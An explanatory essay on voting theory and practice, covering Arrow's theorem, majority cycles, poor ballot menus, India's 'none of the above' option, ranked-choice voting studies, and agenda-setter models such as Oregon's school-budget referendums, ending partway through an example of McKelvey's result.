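# Voting when the options are poor and the facts are disputed

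## What a vote takes as given

Voting lets a group reach one decision when its members want different things. Electorates, parliaments, juries and club committees all use it. Social choice theory, a field on the border of economics, philosophy and political science, studies it. The field goes back to the 1780s, when the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival methods of counting votes. It took its modern form around 1950 with the work of the American economist Kenneth Arrow.

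*Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List 2017) describes an aggregation rule, the central concept of social choice theory, as a procedure that turns the members' votes or preferences into a collective decision. If two members of a committee of three vote for x and the third votes for y, majority rule selects x, while a dictatorship of the third member selects y. Aggregation is only this step from individual preferences or judgments to a collective result. Somebody has to choose the options, and the voters have to make up their minds about them, before the rule applies.

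### Menu, beliefs and values

Three things therefore go into a vote before anyone counts it: a menu, the voters' factual beliefs and the voters' values.

The menu is the set of options that voters can choose from. It includes the fallback, which is what happens if the proposal on the ballot fails, and is often the status quo. An option missing from the menu cannot win, however many people would have liked it. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could keep the status quo or make a clean break with the European Union, but could not vote for anything in between. The ballot was somewhat less specific than this description suggests, because it offered "Leave" without any terms. Voters had to guess what leaving would mean, so they relied partly on their factual beliefs to fill in details that a fuller menu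 might have specified.

A vote combines a person's beliefs and values without recording them separately. In social choice theory, a preference is a person's ranking of the options, which depends on what they expect each option to bring about and how much they would like the result. A simple rule from decision theory combines the two by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose a resident voting on a bypass thinks there is a 70% chance that it will shorten her drive to work, which she values at 10, and a 30% chance that it will only bring noise, which she values at −20. Her sum is 7 − 6 = 1, so she votes yes. If she lowers the first chance to 60% and raises the second to 40%, the sum becomes 6 − 8 = −2 and she votes no, though her values haven't changed. Her neighbour is sure the road will bring nothing but noise, but he votes yes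 because he owns the petrol station beside it. If she also votes yes, their votes are identical, and the count doesn't show that they expected different results.

Arrow's original framework does not require voters to forecast what their choices will bring about. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper that announced his theorem, has people rank "social states", which are complete descriptions of who holds which goods, who does how much work and what the community does together, down to "the erection of statues to famous men". The framework does not assume that voters are selfish, since they can rank these states by any standard, from their own comfort to the equality of incomes. Real ballots list measures, such as a road or a treaty, and each voter has to predict the state of society that a measure would produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice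 Theory* draws the same distinction between fully specified outcomes and uncertain prospects, and it allows that even a unanimous preference may be a bad guide when the options are prospects.

### Majority rule with two options and with three

With two options, majority rule picks the one with more votes. The case for this rule is unusually strong, because Kenneth May proved in 1952 that no other rule meets four modest demands. The rule must accept every possible combination of votes, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and respond positively to votes, so that extra support never hurts an option and one changed vote breaks a tie. A rule that requires two thirds for any change doesn't treat the options alike, because a little over a third of the voters can keep the fallback in place. A group may want that. The presumption of innocence in a jury trial also favors one option, and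 few people object to it.

With more than two options, the natural extension of majority rule is to compare them two at a time and look for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a two-way majority vote. First-past-the-post voting can fail to elect the Condorcet winner. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of voters rank the options x, y, z from best to worst, 33% rank them y, z, x, and 33% rank them z, y, x. Option x wins on first choices, but 66% of voters prefer y to x and 67% prefer y to z, so y is the Condorcet winner. Option x would also lose a two-way vote against z.

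Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner to miss. Condorcet found the standard case, which needs only three voters.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but together they produce a majority cycle. Whichever option the group chooses, two of the three voters would prefer another. Arrow gave the example of a community deciding between disarmament, cold war and hot war. He also thought that then-recent Congresses had shown the pattern in pure form when choosing among no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

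How often this happens depends on how people's rankings are spread. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would be probable in large electorates. Real electorates don't fit that assumption, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from it can make cycles much rarer.

Majority cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options fit on one line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Tax rates are the usual example. If five voters favour rates of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 per cent, 15 beats any higher rate because the three voters who favour 15 or less all vote for it. It beats any lower rate because the three who favour 15 or more do the same. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that the middle voter's favourite beats every other option whenever an odd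 number of voters have single-peaked preferences.

It follows that the three voters in the table cannot have single-peaked preferences, however one arranges A, B and C. Morreau (2014) leaves this as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Every option is some voter's third choice, so whichever option goes in the middle, one voter ranks it below the options on both sides, which single-peaked preferences do not allow.

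### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority voting can break down, then, but perhaps a cleverer rule would not. Arrow's contribution was to stop testing rules one by one. He wrote down what a decent rule should do and asked whether any rule could do it. In the form now standard, there are five conditions on a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
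- It always produces a proper ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y, and not on what they think of some third option.
- There is no dictator, meaning no one person whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options no rule meets all five. (The 1950 paper has slightly different conditions, with a ban on results fixed in advance where the unanimity condition now stands, but the upshot is the same.)

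Arrow illustrated the fourth condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, with a points system of the kind clubs use. Three voters rank four candidates, who get 4, 3, 2 or 1 points from each voter according to their place. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w and the third ranks them z, w, x, y, so x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y drops out, z moves up to second place on two of the lists and ties with x, though nobody has changed their mind about x and z. The presence of y had decided the result, even though all three voters ranked y below x.

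Almost every familiar method that has voters rank three or more options gives up this condition. List identifies two drawbacks. The collective choice between two options can change because people changed their minds about a different option, and voters may gain by misreporting their preferences. Giving up one of the other conditions has drawbacks too. A rule might fail for some combinations of rankings, produce cycles, override a unanimous preference or always follow one person's preferences. The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that "the will of the people" is not a coherent idea. That reading has since lost support. Amartya Sen and others took the theorem to show that rankings alone provide too little information, and that rules using more, such as comparable measures of welfare, can do better. On either reading, no rule is universally best, and choosing one involves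 trade-offs.

Arrow's theorem is about the rule for combining voters' rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the problem arises only after somebody has fixed the alternatives and the people. One of the theorem's conditions is that the rule must work for any combination of rankings of those alternatives, but the alternatives themselves need not be varied, and a list of two options satisfies the condition. None of the conditions concern where the rankings came from, so a voter who has studied the evidence supplies the same kind of input as one who has believed a rumour.

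Given four bad options, even a rule that met all five of Arrow's conditions could only rank them. Arrow's theorem does not apply to a yes-or-no vote, because with only two options majority rule meets every condition, and neither a cycle nor a spoiler is possible. If such a referendum turns out badly even though everyone voted sincerely and officials counted correctly, the theorem does not explain why, and it makes sense to look instead at the options offered and what voters believed.

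### Three standards a vote can fail

A vote can turn out badly in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy distinguishes judging a decision-making method by its outcomes from judging it by qualities of the method itself, such as fairness among people who disagree. To tell different failures apart, it helps to be more specific about what people expect a vote to achieve.

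People may expect a vote to represent what the voters want. When there are two options, majority rule does this well because it leaves the fewest people on the losing side. It also produces the greatest total satisfaction if everyone has the same amount at stake, but it may not if the stakes differ, because a ballot does not record how much a voter cares. Arrow deliberately left this information out because he saw no meaningful way to compare how strongly different people want things. A vote fails to represent what voters want when most of them prefer a losing option to the winner, as in the 34–33–33 example, or when the option they most wanted was not on the ballot.

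People may expect a vote to reach a good or correct decision. A defendant either committed the crime or did not, and a technology is either safe or unsafe, whatever the majority thinks. Condorcet showed that under favourable conditions a large majority is very likely to get such questions right. Policy votes are seldom purely factual, but most depend partly on such facts, and a measure can disappoint its supporters because they were wrong about them.

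Or people may expect a vote to settle the dispute peacefully, with the losers putting up with the result. Williams (2022), in *The Problem of Political Credibility*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, writes that liberal democracies tend to keep the vote "more politically attractive than the pitchfork". Williams treats this as something citizens can see for themselves, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect. The standard requires little of the decision's quality, since a coin toss would meet it if everybody agreed beforehand to abide by the result. When disagreement is deep, defenders of voting rely on this standard more than any other.

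A single vote can pass one of these tests and fail another. A village might vote unanimously to keep drinking from its old well because the villagers mistakenly believe the water is clean. The result represents what they want and nobody disputes it, but they fall ill. Or a vote of 51 to 49 could happen to pick the better policy, and the 49 could refuse to obey it. Whether voting "works" therefore depends on which test is meant.

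### A dam: an invented example

In a made-up example, a town must choose between building a dam and doing nothing, which is the fallback. The town has three groups of equal size, and the dam's value to two of them depends on whether the coming decades are dry or wet.

| Group | Dam, if dry | Dam, if wet | No dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | +1 | −5 | 0 |
| Hotel owners | −5 | +1 | 0 |
| Ratepayers | −1 | −1 | 0 |

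One can imagine reasons for the figures. In dry decades the farmers gain water for their crops, but in wet ones they have given up good land for a reservoir they did not need. The hotel owners want their guests to have a view of a full lake, and a dry spell would leave a mudflat. The ratepayers pay for the reservoir whether the decade is wet or dry. All the payoffs are on one scale, so a loss of 5 to a farmer is as large as a loss of 5 to a hotel owner. Arrow would not have granted that comparison, and no ballot records it.

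The three inputs are easy to tell apart here. The menu is the dam or nothing, the values are the numbers in the table, and the factual question is the weather. Each resident can cast one vote for or against the dam but can't record a forecast on the ballot.

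## When every option is poor

The dam ballot has two options, the dam and doing nothing. Whether they make a poor menu depends on how bad each one is and on what else the town could have done. A menu can be poor in three ways, which may overlap:

- Every option is bad for most people. For each one, the fallback included, most voters expect a result below what they would call acceptable.
- A much better option is missing. The group could legally and practically carry it out, and most voters would much prefer it to everything on the menu.
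- The options are near-copies, so alike that hardly any voter has a reason to care which one wins.

If the town is running out of water, the zero in the "no dam" column may represent real hardship, and both options are bad. If the town could fix its leaking water mains, which would help everyone in both wet and dry decades, the ballot is missing a much better option. If the ballot offered a choice between a 30-metre dam and a 31-metre dam, the options would be nearly identical.

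These problems call for different remedies. A new proposal helps the town with leaking mains but not a town that must let one of two districts flood. Options that are nearly identical may need no remedy. In the earlier tax example, two parties that cared only about winning would both propose 15%, the rate that beats every other. Voters would have no real choice, but they would still get the Condorcet winner.

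Each option can also be unacceptable to most voters even when every voter finds at least one acceptable. For example, three options might each be acceptable to a different third of the voters and unacceptable to the other two thirds.

### What a ballot can record

Suppose one voter would give three options 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, and another would give them 3, 2 and 1. Both rank the options in the same order, so any rule that uses only rankings must treat the two voters alike. No one can tell from the result whether voters thought the winner was good or just the least bad option.

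Approval ballots add some of the missing information. Each voter marks every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. If 33% of voters marked the winner, the result shows that two thirds did not endorse it. But a blank ballot has the same effect on who wins as not voting. A voter who dislikes every option but fears one of them therefore has a reason to approve the others. If voters do this, the published figures overstate how acceptable they find those options.

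Scores, say from 0 to 10, can also show how bad voters find the options. But voters can use the same tactic here, giving the least bad option a 10 to make their ballot count for more. Two voters may also mean different things by a 3, and this difficulty led Arrow to leave such information out.

A "none of the above" (NOTA) line on the ballot lets a voter reject every option with one mark. It does not register the problem in the case of the three thirds, where each option is unacceptable to most people but nobody would choose NOTA. Its effect also depends on the law. If NOTA is binding, a win for it forces a new election, which changes the fallback. India's version leaves the fallback unchanged. *'NOTA Is Not the Same as Right to Reject'* (Vaishnav 2013) drew this distinction when Indians first used NOTA.

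### India's "none of the above" button

India adopted NOTA ("none of the above") partly because voters could hand in a blank paper ballot but couldn't do the same on an electronic voting machine. A civil liberties group petitioned the Supreme Court in 2004, and in 2013 the Court ordered a NOTA button for all state and national elections. Officials count and publish the NOTA votes, but the candidate with the most votes wins even if NOTA gets a majority.

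In *None Of The Above*, Ujhelyi, Chatterjee and Szabó (2020) used this reform to study protest voters. Indian states vote on different calendars, so some held an election soon after the change and others had voted shortly before it. The data cover 6,685 constituency elections in 25 states between 2006 and 2014, of which 1,176 included NOTA. NOTA took 1.5% of the vote on average, ranging from 0.1% to 11%, but it still beat seven of the 11 candidates in the average constituency. In 97 constituencies its share was larger than the winner's margin.

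Turnout rose by about 3 percentage points more in states that had gained the button than in states that had not. A narrower comparison, which followed the same constituencies over time in five states, found a rise of 1.2 points that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The economists then adapted models of how shoppers choose among products to describe how voters choose among candidates, NOTA and staying at home. They fitted the resulting model to the election results and simulated removing the button in 520 constituencies. In the simulation, turnout fell by 1.1 points. In the average constituency, 68% of NOTA voters stayed at home, and the rest spread their votes so widely that the winner changed in only two seats.

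The button therefore brought some dissatisfied people to the polls and made their dissatisfaction visible. There is little sign that it improved the choice of candidates. About three fewer candidates ran per constituency, with most of the drop among independents and small parties, and elections became no closer. Ujhelyi and his colleagues did not test whether parties nominated better people, so that remains possible.

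The 1.5% figure probably understates the share of Indians who found every candidate unacceptable, because pressing the NOTA button means giving up any say between the front-runners, and many discontented people don't vote. In another simulation, Ujhelyi and colleagues estimated that a quarter of abstainers would choose NOTA if voting were compulsory. With abstention at about 25%, that would be roughly 6% of the electorate. NOTA was also more popular where voters had less choice, in constituencies with fewer candidates and in those that the law reserves for candidates from particular castes or tribes.

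Blank and spoiled ballots measure protest less well than NOTA votes because they also include mistakes. *Votos en blanco, nulos y no marcados superaron los 675.000 sufragios* (Sánchez Forero, 2026) reports that more than 675,000 of the 26.27 million voters in Colombia's June 2026 presidential runoff, about 2.6%, cast a blank, invalid or unmarked ballot. The total does not show how many of them meant to reject both candidates.

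### Voters who dislike both candidates

In May 2024, a quarter of American adults had an unfavourable view of both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, according to a survey of 8,638 people reported in Pew Research Center's *Biden, Trump are least-liked pair of major party presidential candidates* (2024). At the same stage of earlier campaigns, the share who viewed both major-party candidates unfavourably was 13% in 2020, 20% in 2016, and no more than about one in ten in the seven elections before that.

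Counting only the quarter of adults who disliked both men understates the problem. Another 36% liked only Trump and 34% liked only Biden, so about six in ten adults disliked Trump and a similar share disliked Biden. By the definition above, each option was bad for most people, even though most people liked one of them.

Biden withdrew in July and Kamala Harris replaced him. Pew Research Center's *Harris Energizes Democrats in Transformed Presidential Race* (2024) reported that by August only 14% disliked both candidates. A Monmouth University poll found that 17% of voters favoured neither Biden nor Trump and 8% favoured neither Harris nor Trump, according to The Hill's *Harris picks up ‘double haters’ as Democratic enthusiasm jumps*. Because the poll asked about both pairings at once, a general change of mood cannot explain the gap.

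Harris's favourability rating had risen from 36% to 44% in the three months since May, mostly because Democrats warmed to her once she was their nominee. Her record had barely changed in that time. Favourability depends partly on party loyalty, so it is a rough guide to the quality of an option and doesn't establish that replacing one candidate made voters' options much better.

A *Wall Street Journal* poll found that 21% of American voters disliked both main parties in the autumn of 2026, up from 13% before the 2022 midterms (quoted in Political Wire's *The ‘Double Haters’ Could Decide the Midterms*, 2026). *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party* (Beaumont and Sanders, 2026) reported that few registered voters thought either party could solve important problems. Such people often vote anyway. Trump won voters who disliked both sides by 17 points in 2016 and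 by 20 in 2024, according to post-election polling cited in *Double Negative Voters* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026).

### How much the menu matters

As a toy example, suppose each option has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and the options independent of one another. A single option then averages 0.5. The better of two falls below x only if both do, which has probability x², so the better one averages 2/3. In general, the best of n options averages n/(n + 1).

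When five options are sorted from worst to best, their average values are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. The best three average 4/6, which is again 2/3.

| Method of choosing | Average quality of the result |
|---|---|
| Pick at random from any unsorted menu | 0.500 |
| Pick the better of two | 0.667 |
| Pick at random among the best three of five | 0.667 |
| Pick the best of three | 0.750 |
| Pick the best of five | 0.833 |

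So an electorate that always picks the better of two options does no better than one that picks at random from a good shortlist. Having more options also makes it less likely that all of them are bad. If anything below 0.5 is unacceptable, two options are both unacceptable a quarter of the time, and five are all unacceptable about 3% of the time.

The shortlist result depends on somebody finding the best three of five, which also takes judgment. Drawing lots among all five would bring the average back to 0.5. The calculation shows that selection before the vote can matter as much as selection by the vote. It does not support the idea that voters might as well toss a coin.

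The assumptions also need testing, starting with independence. If the second option is an exact copy of the first, the better of the two averages 0.5, as if there were only one. If four of five options are copies of each other, there are only two distinct options, and even a perfect choice averages 0.667.

Parties also do not draw candidates at random. Suppose each of two parties has five hopefuls and nominates the best. Voters who pick the better nominee then get the best of all ten, whose quality averages 0.909. If the parties choose by a standard unrelated to quality, such as seniority, the average returns to 0.667. If each party nominates its worst hopeful, it falls to 0.242. A short ballot can therefore offer excellent or terrible candidates, depending on who chose them and by what standard.

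The weakest assumption is that quality is one number on which everybody agrees. Farmers and hotel owners would score the dam differently. Ujhelyi and colleagues found that voters in India, on average, preferred candidates with serious criminal cases against them. One explanation in the literature is that voters take the charges as a sign that a politician will do whatever it takes to protect supporters. An outside observer would probably give the same candidate a lower score because of the charges. The calculation works best when people want roughly the same thing, and it is little help when their interests conflict.

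### Who decides to run

Candidates put themselves forward, or somebody persuades them to. In the 1990s economists began to model the decision to run using "citizen-candidates", ordinary voters who may enter an election at a cost. Suppose a capable hospital manager values being mayor at 100, has a 5% chance of winning, and would lose 10 in money, time and privacy by running. Her expected gain is 5, which is less than she would lose, so she stays out. How good a mayor she would be matters to this calculation only if voters would notice, since that would affect her chance of winning.

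Party gatekeepers may keep a candidate out to avoid splitting their own party's vote. In the 34–33–33 election, x won under first-past-the-post although 66% of voters ranked x last. If y and z belong to the same party, that party loses with both of them on the ballot but would win 66% to 34% with either one alone. Its leaders therefore have a strong reason to push one of them out, and they might push out y, whom two thirds of the voters prefer to z.

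Candidates can do the same thing themselves. If z prefers y to x, z can withdraw and make y the winner. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) call a voting procedure "candidate stable" if, when every potential candidate is running, no loser could change the winner by dropping out. They also require unanimity, meaning that a candidate whom all voters rank first must win. They prove that, with three or more potential candidates, only dictatorships meet both requirements. In a dictatorship, one voter's favourite always wins.

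Their example uses the three rankings from Condorcet's majority cycle. The voters first choose between A and B, and the winner then faces C. Voter 1 likes A best but sees that A would lose to C in the second round, so she votes for B, who beats A and then C. If C withdraws, A beats B by two votes to one. C therefore has a reason to withdraw if C prefers A to B.

The proof builds on Arrow's theorem. Dutta and colleagues first considered cases in which all voters place the same three candidates at the top. In these cases, the two requirements force the procedure to behave as if it followed a consistent collective ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies and one voter must be a dictator. They then used candidate stability to show that the same voter dictates in all such cases.

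The theorem establishes that manipulation is always possible for some set of preferences, but not how often such opportunities arise. When there is a Condorcet winner, a rule that elects that candidate is safe from withdrawals, because the winner still beats every remaining rival after a loser leaves. In the 34–33–33 election, such a rule would choose y whether or not z ran. First-past-the-post creates more opportunities for manipulation, because a minor candidate can split a majority even when the voters' preferences contain no cycle.

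Alaska's Senate race in November 2026 seems to be a crude modern case. A retired teacher, Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., appeared on the ballot beside the sitting senator, Dan S. Sullivan. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) reports that a *New York Times* investigation found that operatives aligned with the senator's Democratic challenger, Mary Peltola, had helped recruit candidates to weaken him. Peltola denied knowing about this, and the teacher denied that his candidacy was illegitimate. On 13 November, with the race still undecided, Peltola had 49.84% of first choices and the senator had 46.09%. Misdirected votes could have decided the race only if more than nine in ten of the roughly 11,300 votes for the other candidates were meant for the senator.

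### Whether a better voting rule brings better candidates

Reformers often respond to complaints about poor candidates by proposing a different voting rule. They argue that people consider the rule when deciding whether to run, so changing it changes who is on the ballot. This is their best reply to the objection that a rule only counts votes for candidates who are already running.

Under ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the last-placed candidate drops out and each of their ballots moves to its next choice, and this repeats until someone has a majority. In the 34–33–33 election, either y or z would drop out, and the other would beat x by 66% to 34%. The party no longer needs to push one of them out of the race. Ranked-choice voting can also spare candidates the expense of a runoff campaign, and it gives them a reason to appeal to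 their rivals' supporters. An open primary, in which candidates of all parties compete on one ballot for places in the general election, further reduces the parties' control. If these changes gave voters four independent options instead of two, the gain from a perfect choice in the toy calculation would be a substantial 0.133.

The most thorough test so far, *Running Towards Rankings* (Colner 2022), is less encouraging. It compared American cities that had adopted ranked-choice voting with similar cities that had not, using data from more than 6,000 elections in 273 cities between 1995 and 2022. Colner registered his plan before collecting the data. The first election under ranked-choice voting attracted about 2.1 extra candidates for mayor and 1.2 for city council, but the increase faded within one election for councils and two for mayors.

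Most of the newcomers were weak. The number of candidates with at least 5% of the vote rose by about 0.5 in mayoral races and 0.7 in council races. The number of serious contenders, meaning those with at least 70% as many votes as the lowest-placed winner, did not change, and neither did the proportions of women and non-white candidates. The *American Journal of Political Science* published the study in 2025, and PoliSciData reports the same pattern in a summary.

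Earlier work had looked more favorable to the reformers. New America's *Candidates and Campaigns* describes a report on 19 places that used ranked-choice voting between 2010 and 2019. In four of them, all cities in the San Francisco Bay Area, women made up 38% of candidates in contested ranked-choice elections, about three points above the highest share in an earlier study of the same cities. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule from a general rise in the number of women running. Colner, who used a comparison group, found no effect.

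His explanation is that family, money, work and encouragement from party figures have mostly settled whether people will run by the time they consider how the city will count the votes. This seems plausible, but many of the cities had held only one or two ranked-choice elections, so his long-run estimates rest on relatively few places. He also studied local contests, where party gatekeepers may matter less than in races for Congress.

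Alaska has gone further than these cities by combining ranked-choice voting with an open primary that sends four candidates to the general election. Supporters argue that this rewards politicians who reach beyond their party's base. Critics object that some long shots advance with little support and some stronger candidates withdraw after the primary, leaving voters fewer real choices than the rules allow. Evidence from one state with no comparison group can't settle the dispute. The Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won the 2026 governor's race with 50.8% of first choices, so second choices weren't counted, but the system may still have influenced who ran.

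California's open primary sends only two candidates to the general election, and both may come from the same party. Voters from other parties may see little difference between them. Before the 2026 election, Mitchell (2026) asked in *Is the Undervote going to be decisive in 2026?* whether people who leave a race blank could decide the result.

On present evidence, a new voting rule can stop similar candidates from ruining each other's chances and can briefly attract more candidates, but nobody has yet shown that it attracts better ones. Alaskans voted against repealing their new rule by 743 votes in 2024 and by 53.5% to 46.5% in 2026. The 2026 measure would also have abolished rules that reveal who pays for political campaigns, so voters who wanted the old party primaries back but liked the disclosure rules could not vote for both.

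## Who writes the ballot, and what happens if voters refuse

Alaskans could only accept or reject the 2026 repeal measure as someone else had drafted it. Whoever decides which options reach the ballot is called the agenda setter. In a referendum this is usually a government, council or school board, and it usually cares about the result.

### A take-it-or-leave-it budget

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) works out how much such a setter can get. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, whether out of greed or, like a school superintendent might, out of a sincere belief in schools. She makes one proposal, with no amendments and no rival proposals. If a majority votes no, the district spends an amount fixed by law, which she doesn't control. In the model, everyone votes, preferences are single-peaked, and the setter knows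 what the voters want.

Suppose the median voter, the one in the middle when voters line up by their ideal budgets, wants to spend 100. He dislikes a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If the fallback is 40, a no vote leaves him 60 short of his ideal. A budget of 160 is also 60 away, so he will accept a budget as high as 160 (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes). If everyone's preferences are symmetric in this way, every voter who wants more than 100 also prefers 160 to 40, so a proposal of 160 passes. With a fallback of 80, a no vote would leave him only 20 short, and the setter could get no more than 120.

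| Fallback | Highest budget that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 40 | 160 |
| 80 | 120 |
| 100 or more | No increase passes |

For a fallback q below 100, the limit is 200 − q, so a worse fallback lets the setter get more. The median voter gains nothing from a proposal at the limit. If the fallback is 40, for example, the limit is 160, which is exactly as bad for him. If anyone could add a proposal, somebody would propose 100, and it would beat both.

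A rule that no money may be spent without the voters' consent can hurt the voters it appears to protect. It sets the fallback at zero, so the median voter approves 200, and he would be better off if the board could spend 80 without asking him. Romer and Rosenthal made the same point about "zero-base budgeting", a plan before the US Congress in the 1970s to make agencies justify their whole budgets afresh, because an agency that nobody wanted to close could use closure as a threat.

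They also imagined a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one, although in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the old bridge's condition would not affect the new one's size. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one so expensive that all of them would have preferred something cheaper.

The setter also has a reason to offer few options. If the ballot offered both 120 and 160, the median voter would choose 120. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) formally predicts that a setter who may propose two budgets at once should propose only one.

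### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts nearly met the model's conditions. Each could levy a certain sum without a vote, under a formula based on its 1916 spending. School officials had to ask the voters for anything more. In many districts the permitted sum was too small to open the schools, and in some it was zero.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, after allowing for income, tax shares and family size. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Above the threshold, proposals rose slightly with the fallback, although the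 simple model predicted they would fall. The threat of closed schools seems to have mattered more than the exact size of the fallback.

The threat was real, because some districts did shut their schools for months. Even so, officials misjudged the voters fairly often. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Of the 42 that lost the first vote, 19 then proposed the same budget or a slightly higher one. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more parents voted as closure came nearer, which would explain why officials saw little need to cut.

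In May 1987 Oregonians changed the fallback by approving a "safety net" that let a district levy as much as it had the year before, even if its voters refused. The measure passed by 223,417 votes to 178,839, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. In the model, this greatly reduces the largest budget the setter can get. Suppose last year's budget was 100 and rising costs have lifted the median voter's ideal to 105. The setter can get at most 110 when the fallback is last year's budget, compared with 210 when it is zero.

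Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared budgets before the change with those from 1987 to 1990. They found that the safety net sharply reduced the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Voters had forced schools to close nine times since 1976, but *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that by September 1987, 37 of the 304 districts, with about 15% of the state's pupils, were relying on the safety net. Critics called it a "safety noose". *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989) reported that 48 districts were relying on it by May 1989. One of them, in Josephine County, had laid off 65 employees in two years and had no music, art or physical-education teachers.

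So a better fallback protected voters from an all-or-nothing threat, but it also let them refuse money that some schools badly needed. The change was an improvement if the old budgets were too high. We can't tell from the model whether they were, because its standard is what the median voter wants, and that voter may not have children at school.

Two further studies support the main finding. *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996), which analyzed Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986, also concluded that the threat of closure won more spending than the median voter wanted. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1992) found that large districts in New York behaved more like the model's setter, while small ones stayed closer to the median voter.

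Swiss referendums appear to have reduced spending, but voters there had a tolerable fallback. Feld and Matsusaka, in *Budget Referendums and Government Spending*, estimated that compulsory referendums on new programmes cut spending by 19% in the median canton between 1980 and 1998. If voters rejected a new programme, they carried on without something they had never had, so the setter had little to threaten them with.

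Voters' beliefs about the fallback can matter as much as the fallback itself. Ladha and colleagues found that Oregon voters acted as if state grants did not exist. Counting the grants would have put nearly every district above the $211 threshold, so many voters probably feared a closure that was not going to happen. *When Voters Make Laws* (Garrett and McCubbins 2008) describes a hospital district near San Diego that asked voters in 2006 for up to $596 million in bonds. The campaign portrayed the hospital buildings as in danger of collapse and implied that they would have to close without the money. The measure failed, as did a similar one later that year, which won about 65% of the vote but needed two thirds. The district then considered redrawing its boundaries to include more supportive voters.

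### One question at a time

A setter with several projects can also gain by choosing which ones voters see together. Garrett and McCubbins illustrate this with five voters and five projects, each costing $100 million. Every voter is willing to pay for two projects in all, and a project needs a two-thirds majority, or four of the five votes.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
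| First | Schools | Traffic | Water | Police | Fire |
| Second | Traffic | Water | Fire | Fire | Schools |
| Third | Water | Police | Police | Schools | Traffic |
| Fourth | Police | Fire | Schools | Traffic | Water |
| Fifth | Fire | Schools | Traffic | Water | Police |

If the ballot lists schools, traffic and water, each voter supports the two they like best of those three. Schools and traffic get four votes each and pass. That spends all the money, and a later ballot on police and fire fails. If the first ballot lists schools, police and fire instead, police and fire pass and schools lose. If all five appear together, nothing passes. The voters' preferences are the same in every case, and they always vote sincerely.

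In September 1982, voters in Austin, Texas, faced 25 separate bond questions worth $422.4 million, and in September 1984 they faced another 28 worth $955 million. All 53 passed. Voters could only answer yes or no to each question, so they could not say, for example, that they wanted a library only if a sewer bond failed. In August 1992, the city asked voters to approve $364 million of new borrowing and, on the same ballot, to cancel some of the borrowing they had approved in 1984 and 1985.

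Garrett and McCubbins conclude that voters could probably have had better results, but their evidence for this is weaker than their theory. Most of the 1982 measures won more than 70% of the vote, which would also be expected if people simply wanted the sewers and libraries. But turnout was only 22%, so it is hard to know what Austin as a whole wanted.

Their argument is stronger where a city, a county and a school district all tax the same people. If each expects voters to refuse new taxes once the total reaches some level, each has a reason to ask first and to ask for more than it needs. Voters may then have already paid for a minor project when an urgent one reaches the ballot.

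### How far a setter can go

When options differ in several respects at once, majority cycles are much harder to avoid than in votes on one budget or a list of separate projects, and a setter who controls the order of votes can exploit them. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that a chain of majority votes generally connects almost any two such options. A setter can therefore start from nearly any policy and reach nearly any other, including one that is worse for everybody than some alternative.

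For example, three people share $90 equally, and one of them, the setter, makes each proposal and also votes.

| | Setter | Second voter | Third voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| After the first vote | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| After the second vote | 89 | 0 | 1 |

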